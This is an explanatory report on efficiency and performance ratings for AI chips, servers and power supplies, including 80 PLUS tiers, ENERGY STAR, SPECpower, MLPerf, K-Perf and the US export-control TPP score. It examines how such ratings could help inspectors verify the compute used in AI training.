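# Certified efficiency and performance ratings for AI chips and training clusters

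## What hardware ratings are and why they matter for overseeing AI

A hardware rating is a published score or tier from a defined test of a piece of equipment. Examples include 80 PLUS, a label for computer power supplies that waste little of the electricity they draw, and ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency mark, which covers servers as well as household appliances. Ratings let people who cannot test equipment themselves, usually buyers, rely on somebody else's measurements. AI chips have similar scores, mostly for speed. Some governments have written AI rules that depend on how much computing a company does, but they mostly rely on the company's own report of that amount. A trustworthy rating might let an official or a treaty inspector check part of the reported figure.

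### Chips, operations and energy

An accelerator is a chip built to do many calculations at once, which is most of what training an AI model involves. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images; Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Developers of large models connect accelerators with fast links to form a training cluster, which they use to train a single model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips.

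The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models competition between states over AI, treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second, does 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

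Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Most accelerators do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, often about twice as many, so a speed quoted without its precision is nearly useless for comparison.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy use is the total over time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours (kWh). An AI chip's energy efficiency is the number of FLOP it performs per joule, which equals its FLOP/s per watt.

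The same chip can have several correct efficiency figures, depending on the number format and how much of its peak speed is put to use. An invented accelerator with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and a steady draw of 1,000 watts has a peak efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule. Over a day it uses 24 kWh and could do at most 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Real training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 40 per cent of the peak goes into the arithmetic the model needs (this share is the utilisation, or MFU), the day's useful work drops to about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency drops by the same proportion if the power draw stays the same. If switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed at the same wattage, its peak efficiency also doubles, with no change to the hardware.

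In November 2026, *AI 학습에 전기 44kWh"...TTA, MLPerf 전력평가 국내 첫 등재* (박, 2026) reported the first Korean power measurement listed in MLPerf Training, a public set of speed tests for AI hardware. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, used one server with four accelerators to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to a fixed level of quality. The job took about 19 hours 47 minutes and 44 kWh, an average draw of roughly 2.2 kilowatts. Unlike a datasheet, this measured run gives the time and energy used for a known task. The number of operations cannot be determined from these figures, since another server could use the same 44 kWh to do more or less arithmetic.

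### The parts of a rating scheme

A working rating scheme needs a defined test, a metric, a tier or threshold for judging the result, someone to run the test, and some way to catch false claims. K-Perf, a South Korean scheme for domestically designed AI chips, has most of these. Korean suppliers had been measuring their chips against different standards, so customers could not compare them. According to Asia Economy's *2026 to Mark Korea's Rise as a Top 3 AI Powerhouse* (2025), a council of 12 client and supplier companies and three other organisations would address this by using a common set of models, conditions and metrics. The conditions include precision and the length of the input and output text. The metrics include throughput (how much text the chip handles per second) and latency (how long a user waits).

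K-Perf bases its threshold on what customer companies need. Digital Today reported in June 2026 that Korea's science ministry, TTA and a government research-planning institute had tested two chips, FuriosaAI's Renegade and Rebellions' Rebel-100, and that both met the threshold. By October the scheme had its first application at a public body, the electricity utility KEPCO, according to Edaily's *국산 AI반도체, 실험실 넘어 전력현장으로”…K-Perf 첫 적용* (2026).

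Schemes most easily neglect the last part, catching false claims. A maker can send the tester an unusually good sample, or change the product after it passes. The usual defence is a surveillance test, in which someone takes units from the market and measures them again. Digital Today's account of K-Perf includes no such test.

Even an accurate score applies only to the conditions of the test. TTA (2022) published a server's results on TPCx-AI, an industry benchmark for AI workloads, with a warning that results in other environments "may vary significantly" and no warranty of performance. Such disclaimers are routine for buyers, but the limitation is a bigger problem for inspectors, because a cluster under investigation may run quite different work from the benchmark, and its operator may have chosen that work.

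Who vouches for a rating matters a great deal. When a maker publishes its own figures, such as in a datasheet, it chooses the test conditions and takes the measurements itself. This is quick and cheap, and the figures may well be accurate, but outsiders can rely only on the maker's reputation.

Review by competitors is a stronger check. According to Lim (2021), MLPerf arose when more than 20 companies claimed to be developing top-performing AI chips and there was no common standard for comparing them. Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own machines, and rival submitters can examine the results before publication. Rivals know how scores can be inflated and have good reason to expose it.

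The people who run rating schemes have much less reason to look for scores that are too low than for scores that are too high, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these schemes for oversight. A chip seller courting customers is tempted to overstate performance, but a seller trying to stay under an export limit, or an operator trying to stay under a treaty limit, is tempted to understate it. A scheme that checks only for overstatement would be of little help in catching understatement.

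In independent certification, a body separate from the maker confirms that a product meets a stated requirement, which may have nothing to do with speed. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that in May 2026 two Chinese state evaluation centres certified nine domestic AI chips for government procurement, including Huawei's Ascend 910. The certificates are valid for three years. UDN's *AI晶片納入陸認證體系* lists the criteria as the developer's command of core technology, its security safeguards and its capacity for sustained development. A chip can therefore hold a state certificate even if no one has certified its speed or power draw.

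### Why governments look at compute

"Compute" is short for computing power, and compute governance means steering AI through the hardware it runs on. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard case for it. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once they are public, because people can copy them at almost no cost, and access to a trained model is nearly as hard to restrict. A chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Officials can also count chips and measure their specifications, which they cannot do with talent or ideas.

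The chips also come from only a few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. A rule applied at any of these steps covers most of the world's supply.

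Counting chips is harder in practice than in principle. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware from public sources. Epoch traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company, but it identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, and inspectors with legal powers would presumably do better.

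Sastry and colleagues also concede that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, that some dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give people a motive to evade them. They are more confident about measurement, writing that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is much less confident, finding that officials in the EU, the US and the UK depend on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none of the three has set up an independent technical check. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023 set reporting thresholds until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary cooperation.

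Both claims can be right, because one concerns the hardware's capacity, which someone can measure on a test bench, and the other concerns the work the hardware has actually done, which depends on how long it ran, at what precision and how well its operator used it. Sastry and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and add that measures of training compute are not yet fully standardised. A rating describes capacity directly, but it helps establish the work done only when combined with records of use.

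Agreements between states would need both quantities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Its list of claims worth verifying includes the size and speed of the compute used to train and run models.

### Three jobs for a rating

The simplest use of hardware ratings is to sort chips by performance, so that inspectors, who cannot monitor every computer, know which chips to track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose leaving out facilities that could not support a large training run, partly by labelling certain chips "AI chips" and ignoring the rest. US export controls already sort chips in a similar way, using a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations.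 The threshold has to be low enough to cover capable chips but high enough to exclude ordinary computers, which would overwhelm inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so exempting a site merely because it is small is risky.

A rating could also help inspectors estimate computation from energy use. Data centres already have electricity meters, and an inspector who knows a cluster's efficiency in FLOP per joule can convert kilowatt-hours into an estimate of FLOP. That estimate can be far off, however. For the invented chip from earlier, an inspector who saw 24 kWh on the meter and knew only the 16-bit peak rating would infer up to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, two and a half times the useful work the chip did. If the operator had secretly run it at 8 bits, the true ceiling would be twice as high. Ansari considers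 power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but notes that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation using power readings alone, and that no published study gives an error rate.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using power readings for compute accounting, which means checking that the computation an operator declares adds up to what its chips could have done. A rating would have to support a step they list as unsolved, which is predicting the best achievable utilisation and the corresponding power draw from a workload and a cluster's specifications. A certified efficiency figure would supply only one input to that prediction.

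Ratings also make it possible to count different kinds of chips in one unit. A country's stock of accelerators mixes makers and generations, and a cap on the number of chips would favour whoever owned the newest ones. Researchers often convert to "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. For instance, Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility, about the smallest that satellites detect reliably, with roughly 10,000 H100s. The conversion rate depends on what is measured. Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips all affect performance, so a new chip might equal two H100s on one task and three on another. Parties to an agreement would have to agree on one test and accept its distortions.

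### What existing schemes were built for

Most current schemes serve buyers, including MLPerf, K-Perf and an earlier TTA programme that tested the speed and power efficiency of Korean AI servers. The TTA programme responded to customers' reluctance to buy servers whose performance they could not confirm, according to Asia Economy's *TTA Supports Promotion and Market Expansion for Domestic AI Server Manufacturers*. Sellers want more of this too. Participants at a government-led roundtable in Seoul in February 2026 said that Korean chips needed "national certification" to break into public procurement, as reported in Asia Economy's *Only a Physical AI Semiconductor Promotion Center Will Make K-NPUs Sell*. By contrast, 80 PLUS and ENERGY STAR are meant to save electricity, and total processing performance is used for export control.

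No known scheme rates hardware for the purpose of overseeing AI training, and nothing published since early 2026 seems to have changed that. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. The measures they list include on-site inspectors, chip registries, power monitoring, and limits on a chip's FLOP rate and precision, but not certified hardware ratings. This omission is a little odd, since nobody can enforce a limit on FLOP rate without an agreed way to measure it. Their comparison left out proposals that introduce only a single policy, so it could have missed one that dealt only with ratings. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches equipment that rival states could fit to existing hardware to check how it is used, rather than to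 rate it.

Most of the new testing schemes of 2026 cover software. The White House finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a programme that accredits the companies that do the testing. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Biometric Update) describes three new British Standards Institution assessments, which cover biometric systems, language-model applications and the management of product risks. For hardware, the closest example in force is a US rule of January 2026 that requires independent testing before chips of the Nvidia H200 class can be exported to China.

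## Load conditions and efficiency tiers

The efficiency of a power supply, server or accelerator varies with its load, so rating schemes fix one or more test loads in advance. The choice of loads is partly a guess about how people will use the equipment, and the rating is misleading when that guess is wrong.

### Power supplies and the 80 PLUS tiers

A power supply converts alternating current from the wall into the low-voltage direct current that computer parts need. Its efficiency is its output power divided by its input power, and the lost power becomes heat. Part of the loss is nearly fixed, because the control circuits and fan need power however little the supply delivers. Another part grows with the square of the current. At low load the fixed loss is large compared with the power delivered, and near full load the current-dependent loss dominates, so efficiency usually peaks between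 the two.

When the 80 PLUS programme began in 2004, it required only that a power supply be at least 80 per cent efficient at 20, 50 and 100 per cent of its rated output. A tester connects an adjustable electrical load, sets it to each of these levels in turn, and measures the power going in and coming out. If the supply controls its own fan, the tester first runs the supply for 30 minutes or five fan cycles so that the reading settles. The test takes place at room temperature, and the same supply would probably be slightly less efficient inside a hot server.

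The basic label also requires a power factor of at least 0.9 at full load. Power factor is the real power a device draws divided by the product of its voltage and current. A supply that draws 1,000 watts at a power factor of 0.9 needs 1,111 volt-amperes, and engineers must size the wiring and backup equipment for the larger number. A kilowatt-hour meter records only real power, so a poor power factor affects the electrical capacity a building needs much more than it affects the energy reading.

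As supplies improved, the programme added Bronze, Silver and Gold tiers in 2008, then Platinum and Titanium. CLEAResult (2025), the company that runs the programme, announced the Ruby tier for data-centre supplies in March 2025. The top four tiers set these minimum efficiencies for 230-volt supplies of the kind that data centres install in redundant pairs:

| Tier | 5% load | 10% load | 20% load | 50% load | 100% load |
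|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | none | 85% | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| Platinum | none | 88% | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| Titanium | none | 90% | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Ruby | 90% | 91% | 95% | 96.5% | 92% |

Ruby also requires a power factor of 0.90 at the two lowest loads and 0.96 at the rest. Its efficiency requirement at half load is only half a percentage point higher than Titanium's, and the bigger change is the new test at 5 per cent load. CLEAResult explains the test by noting that data centre operators often fit two power supplies to a server so that either can run the whole machine if the other fails. When both are working they share the load, so neither runs above half its capacity, and each runs at 5 per cent when the server draws a tenth of what one supply can deliver.

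A 2,000-watt power supply that just meets the Titanium requirements would draw 1,042 watts at half load, deliver 1,000 and give off 42 as heat. Over a day, it would deliver 24 kWh and waste 1 kWh. At 10 per cent load, it would draw 222 watts, deliver 200 and give off 22 as heat. Over a day, it would deliver 4.8 kWh and waste 0.53 kWh. The total waste is smaller at low load, but the waste per kilowatt-hour delivered is more than two and a half times as large. A supply that just met the Ruby requirements would give off about 36 watts of heat at half load and 20 watts at 10 per cent load.

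These tiers are useful to an inspector who has only a meter at the wall, even though the differences between them are small. Each tier sets a minimum efficiency, and no supply can be more than 100 per cent efficient. If a meter shows 1,042 watts going into a Titanium supply at half load, between 1,000 and 1,042 watts must be reaching the server, provided the supply still performs as it did when tested. This uncertainty of about 4 per cent is much smaller than the factor of two that can come from not knowing a chip's numerical precision.

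### How server tests set their load steps

Load is harder to define for a server than for a power supply, because a server's output is many kinds of work rather than power. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes computer benchmarks. Its SPECpower_ssj2008 test runs a Java business application and defines load as a fraction of the server's own maximum speed.

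The software first measures that maximum. In a result that SPEC (2010) published, the server made three calibration runs at full speed, and the software used the average of the last two, 20,069,040 operations per second, as the 100 per cent level. The test then set targets of 100 per cent of that rate, 90 per cent, and so on down to 10 per cent, and finished with "active idle", in which the server is ready for work but receives none. The server came close to each target. At the 50 per cent step, the target was 10,034,520 operations per second and the server reached 10,034,224.

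According to Tom's Hardware's *SIPEW 2008*, SPEC chose these load steps because servers spend most of their time at low load but are almost never completely idle. The software excludes the first seconds and last moments of each step, when the server is still changing speed. IT Jungle (2008) noted that the workload stresses the processors and memory but not storage or network links.

The test calculates its overall score by dividing average performance by average power across all eleven steps. The idle step adds power but no work, so a server that draws a lot of power at idle scores lower. For example, two hypothetical servers each reach a million operations per second, and their power rises linearly from idle to full load. Server A draws 50 watts at idle and 250 at full load, while server B draws 150 and 200. At full load, B is more efficient, with 5,000 operations per second per watt against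 A's 4,000. Over the eleven steps, both average 500,000 operations per second, but A averages 150 watts and B averages 175. A therefore has the higher overall score, at 3,333 operations per second per watt against B's 2,857.

This result makes sense for a company whose web servers run at half capacity at night. It would be the wrong basis for choosing a machine to train a model around the clock, because B would do more work for the same electricity.

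### SERT and the ENERGY STAR score

SPEC's later Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) replaces the single Java application with many small test programs, called worklets, which perform tasks such as data compression, encryption, sorting, and reading from memory and storage. SPEC's *The SERT 2 Metric and the Impact of Server Configuration* (2021) describes a way to combine the worklet scores into one, so that buyers don't have to compare a long list.

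The averages are geometric: for *n* numbers, multiply them all together and take the *n*th root. This stops one unusually large value from dominating. For each worklet, SPEC takes the geometric mean of normalised performance and the geometric mean of power over the load levels. ENERGY STAR, whose current server specification took effect in January 2024, divides the first by the second and multiplies by 1,000. It then takes geometric means again to produce a score for the processor from seven worklets, one for memory from two, and one for storage from two. The final step weights the three:

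Overall score = processor^0.65 × memory^0.30 × storage^0.05

A server that scores 30 for its processor, 25 for memory and 10 for storage gets an overall score of 26.9. That is just enough for a rack-mounted server with one processor, which needs 26.4, but not for one with two, which needs 30.4. Doubling the processor score would raise the overall score by 57 per cent, while doubling the storage score would raise it by less than 4 per cent. The weights reflect a judgement about what servers are for, and different weights could rank the same servers in a different order.

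Idle power cannot be included in this calculation as it is in SPECpower, because performance at idle is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero. ENERGY STAR requires makers to measure and publish idle power separately but sets no limit on it. *SERT Active Efficiency* (2018), by the industry group The Green Grid, uses power measurements from SERT runs to argue that servers already spend significant time idle during the active tests, so a separate idle limit would add complexity without any benefit. This argument is reasonable for short gaps between tasks but weaker for servers that sit unused for hours, because their owners care about idle power itself.

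The specification also requires large single-output power supplies to reach 90 per cent efficiency at 10 per cent load, 94 per cent at 20, 96 per cent at 50 and 91 per cent at full load, the same figures as 80 PLUS Titanium. A maker can certify a family of servers, which may have hundreds of configurations, by testing a low-end, a typical and a high-end version, but every version it sells under the label must qualify. The laboratory measures power between the wall supply and the server, with an instrument accurate to within 1 per cent.

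Certified servers must also report their own power draw to the operator's software. The reading generally has to be within 5 per cent of the true value, though the required accuracy is never tighter than 10 watts for each power supply. These sensors would be useful to an inspector, who would have to calibrate them independently because ENERGY STAR checks their accuracy from component datasheets, or accepts the maker's declaration where there is no datasheet.

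### Accelerator servers are mostly out of scope

Most of the machines that matter for AI oversight cannot earn the ENERGY STAR server label. The program excludes servers with built-in accelerators, servers sold only with accelerators, and high-performance computing systems, a category whose definition mentions deep learning and AI. If accelerators are optional, the laboratory removes them before the efficiency test, so a server can earn the label without any test of the efficiency of the chips that use most of its electricity. The maker separately reports each accelerator card's idle power, calculated as the server's idle power with the card installed minus its idle power without it.

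The exclusion dates back to at least 2017, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then led the programme, said that it had too little data to set efficiency levels for servers with built-in accelerators and no method for testing them, according to PowerPulse's *ENERGY STAR Seeks Comments on Draft 2 V3.0 Computer Server Specification* (2017). SERT 3 may provide a method. SPEC lists AI, machine learning and stress tests for GPUs among the tool's targets, and described it as under development in September 2024.

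A new tool would still need a government programme to adopt it. In March 2026, the newest document on ENERGY STAR's page for the server specification was a September 2024 memo about a minor SERT update. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) reports that the EPA has not worked on updating any specifications since early 2025, when its plans to eliminate the programme became known. The Department of Energy is due to take over the programme by July 2027, and an ENERGY STAR test for AI servers seems unlikely before then.

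### What load means for an accelerator

To fill this gap, a tester would first have to decide what counts as a load. The kind of work matters more than the percentage that monitoring software shows for a GPU, which is a poor guide because a chip can be busy all the time and do very little arithmetic.

Large language models answer a question in two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues), which presents a tool for measuring the power that language models use, describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory speed.

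To write one token, a chip must fetch essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, from memory. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, a weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does about one FLOP per byte fetched. If the hypothetical accelerator from the previous section, which has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has memory that delivers 4 × 10^12 bytes per second, it can do only 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s when writing one answer at a time, or 0.4 per cent of its peak. At a power draw of 500 watts, that is 8 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. The same accelerator reached 10^12 FLOP per joule, 125 times as much, on dense matrix arithmetic, where the chip reuses each number many times after fetching it.

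Operators narrow this gap by answering many users in a batch. With 32 answers in progress, the hypothetical chip uses each weight it fetches for all 32 and could reach about 13 per cent of its peak. (This ignores the memory traffic for each user's own text, which grows with conversation length.) Batch size is therefore part of the load condition, along with prompt length and precision.

Niu and colleagues built their tool to vary such settings. They tested it on a cluster of eight servers, each with four Nvidia H100s, using models from one billion to 405 billion parameters. The tool labels each power reading with the stage in progress, so it can report the energy for processing the prompt separately from the energy for each token generated. It mainly uses sensors in the chips and servers, while MLPerf Power, the energy part of the MLPerf tests, usually relies on external meters.

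They also found that GPUs typically account for over 60 per cent of a server's energy during this work. The rest goes to processors, memory, fans and other parts, so a rating of the accelerator alone can leave out a substantial share of the energy measured at the wall.

An idle accelerator draws power but does no FLOP, so its efficiency is zero. A cluster that sits idle for half the day therefore has a lower daily efficiency than any test under load would suggest. A useful rating would give separate results for idle, text generation at stated batch sizes, and dense matrix arithmetic, which is the closest of the three to the bulk of a training run.

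### Power limits and the most efficient speed

Data-centre GPUs also commonly let operators set a power limit below the maximum. The chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay under that limit, which makes it slower but often lets it do more arithmetic per joule.

A simplified model shows why. The power a chip spends on switching its circuits is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage. Over much of the operating range a slower clock allows a proportionally lower voltage, so this switching power falls with the cube of the speed. Memory, leakage and other overheads use a certain amount of power regardless. If the overhead is *S* watts and switching takes *D* watts at full speed, then at a fraction *f* of full speed:

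Power = S + D × f³

Arithmetic per joule is proportional to *f* divided by this power. It is highest when the overheads, S, equal 2 × D × f³, which is two-thirds of the total. Running faster than this uses more energy per operation because the voltage is higher, and running slower does too because the overheads draw power for longer.

Suppose the invented 1,000-watt accelerator has 300 watts of overhead and 700 watts of switching power, and does dense 16-bit arithmetic at full speed for its power limit. The formula gives these values, which are calculated and not measured:

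| Power limit | Speed, share of maximum | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 100% | 1.00 × 10^12 |
| 800 W | 89% | 1.12 × 10^12 |
| 600 W | 75% | 1.26 × 10^12 |
| 450 W | 60% | 1.33 × 10^12 |
| 350 W | 41% | 1.19 × 10^12 |

Efficiency peaks at 450 watts, where it is a third higher than at full power. Real chips will have different curves. Every chip has a minimum voltage, and once the chip reaches it, slowing the clock further saves much less power. The best setting also depends on the type of work, since a chip waiting for memory loses little speed when its arithmetic units run more slowly. A tester can find the peak for a given chip and workload only with a sweep, which runs the same job at a series of power limits.

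The power limit at which efficiency peaks also depends on which components the measurement includes. If each accelerator's share of the processors, fans and network adds a constant 200 watts, the overhead rises to 500 watts, and the chip's most efficient power limit rises from 450 to 550 watts. A whole server is therefore most efficient when its chips run somewhat faster than would be most efficient for the chips alone.

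Suppose an inspector uses an efficiency rating taken at full power to calculate the most computation that a metered amount of energy could have produced. The hypothetical chip uses 10.8 kWh in a day at 450 watts. At the full-power rating of 10^12 FLOP per joule, the inspector would calculate a maximum of 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. But the chip could have done 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP with that energy, using a setting it already offers, so the inspector's maximum would be too low by a quarter.

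The operator would, however, need about 67 per cent more chips to finish in the same time. Accelerators are expensive, so a commercial company has a strong reason to run them fast, but a state trying to stay under an energy limit might accept the expense of buying more. A rating meant for oversight should therefore give both the efficiency at full power and the best efficiency found across a range of power limits.

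### Fixed tiers and relative bands

80 PLUS grades measured efficiency against fixed tiers. A power supply that meets the Gold requirements keeps meeting them however good its competitors become, and buyers can compare supplies tested years apart. But many products eventually reach the top tier, and the programme has to add another one.

The main alternative is to grade each product against the others on the market. The *AI Energy Score* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, uses this method to give each AI model between one and five stars for energy use on a particular task. Because the score rates software rather than equipment, as 80 PLUS does, the hardware has to stay constant, so every official result comes from Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory.

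The test covers ten tasks, including text generation, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the model handles 1,000 queries ten times, and the published figure is the average energy in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. This figure counts only the GPU's energy, so calculating a total requires adding the energy used by other components and then accounting for the building's overheads with a factor called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The batch size is always one, which allows a fair comparison between models but, as the arithmetic above suggests, poorly represents a large service that answers many users together.

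Hugging Face's documentation gives two different rules for awarding five stars. One divides the range of GPU energy on each task into five equal bands and gives five stars to models in the lowest band. The other gives five stars to the 20 per cent of models that use the least energy. If nine models used between 10 and 28 watt-hours and a tenth used 110, each band would be 20 watt-hours wide, so nine models would get five stars under the first rule and two under the second. A regulator who wrote either rule into law would need to specify which one applied.

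Hugging Face recalculates the stars about every six months, when new models join the list, but doesn't retest the old ones. A model's stars can therefore change while its watt-hours stay the same, so each label carries its date. Suppose the models on the list range from 10 to 110 watt-hours. One that uses 60 falls in the middle band and has three stars. If somebody then submits a model that uses 510, the bands become 100 watt-hours wide, and the 60-watt-hour model moves up to five stars.

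ENERGY STAR uses a fixed threshold that officials revise from time to time. According to the Congressional Research Service, they typically review a specification once half the products sold in a category meet it. A product must meet the version in force on the day it was made, so buyers can tell from the version number which standard applied.

Relative bands help shoppers find the best product currently on sale, but they would work badly in an arms-control agreement. If a treaty restricted chips in the top fifth of the performance range, the release of one much faster chip could move every older chip out of the restricted band, even though the older chips were as capable as before.

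## Peak performance scores in export law

US export controls sort AI chips by fixed thresholds. The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which expresses the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, uses TPP to decide which chips need a licence for sale to China and many other countries. An exporter can calculate the score from a datasheet in a few minutes, without testing the chip.

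### How to calculate TPP

Controlled AI chips fall under an entry in the export rules called 3A090, and a technical note to that entry defines TPP. The definition was Technical Note 1 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the Bureau now cites it as Technical Note 2. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Makers count it as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TOPS or FLOPS figure on the datasheet. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

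The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers counts as doing 16-bit operations.

Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels out the speed that chips gain at lower precision. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's score differs between formats, its TPP is the highest score. For example, a chip that did 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 400 trillion at 8 bits would score 1,600 and 3,200, so its TPP would be 3,200.

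Many accelerators can also skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips double their nominal speed this way if half of a model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern, and datasheets often list the doubled figure. TPP uses the "dense" figure, which assumes no skipping.

The Bureau added these details in response to complaints. The first version of the rule, from October 2022, multiplied bits by TOPS, and companies told the Bureau that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. One asked whether the wording about manipulating bits would cover parts for routers and switches. The Bureau conceded that the calculation was ambiguous and redefined it in terms of multiply-accumulate operations.

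### The H200 and the MI325X

Nvidia's datasheet for the H200 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit format gives the same result, since the chip does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Published TPP figures for the H200 disagree, possibly because some people missed the footnote, which would give 31,664, and others rounded the dense rate to 989, which would give 15,824.

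AMD lists the MI325X's peak dense 16-bit rate as 1,307.4 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,918. The 8-bit rate gives the same TPP to within rounding.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider licences for China and Macau case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The H200 is well below the TPP limit, but the MI325X is within half a per cent of it, so officials probably chose the number to include that chip. Using the sparse figure for the H200 would wrongly put it far over the limit.

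### Older scores for computers

Export officials scored computers for decades before TPP. Until 2006 they used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one. The measure also had an elaborate formula for systems with several processors.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) lists the faults of this score. The score arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a row of numbers, compared with large collections of simpler processors. Including short numbers also complicated the calculation, with "no offsetting benefit to national security". Since 1999 people had suggested alternatives, including counting processors or adding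 memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but officials found that some of these raised problems of definition.

They settled on adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each vector processor's peak rate by 0.9 and each other processor's by 0.3, then adds up the results for the whole computer.

Adjusted peak performance leaves out operations on short numbers. That made sense when the main worry was weapons simulation, which needs high precision, but it meant the score barely reflected AI performance, because AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, does only about one trillion 64-bit operations per second. A server with eight of them would have an adjusted peak performance of at most 7.2 weighted teraFLOPS, against a control limit of 70 in 2023. TPP counts operations on short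 numbers as well.

Adjusted peak performance also differs from TPP in that it covers a whole computer rather than one chip. A computer falls under the AI chip controls only if at least one chip inside it does. Eight chips with a TPP of 1,500 each have a combined score of 12,000, but none of them reaches any of the thresholds. Ansari points out that the controls depend on somebody preventing restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but do not themselves prevent it.

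### Chips made to fit the rules

A published threshold gives chip makers a design target. The October 2022 rule controlled only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. It included the second condition because large training runs depend on fast links between accelerators.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links slowed to 400 GB/s. It then made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. The table uses the makers' published figures for the server-board versions of these and other chips, with TPP calculated as above. Link speed includes only the dedicated links between accelerators.

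| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Link speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | 896 |

The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but the chip needed no export licence because its links to other chips were too slow to meet the rule's separate link-speed threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for communication. Losing 15 per cent of the blocks is a real penalty for slower links, but far too small to keep anyone from training a large model.

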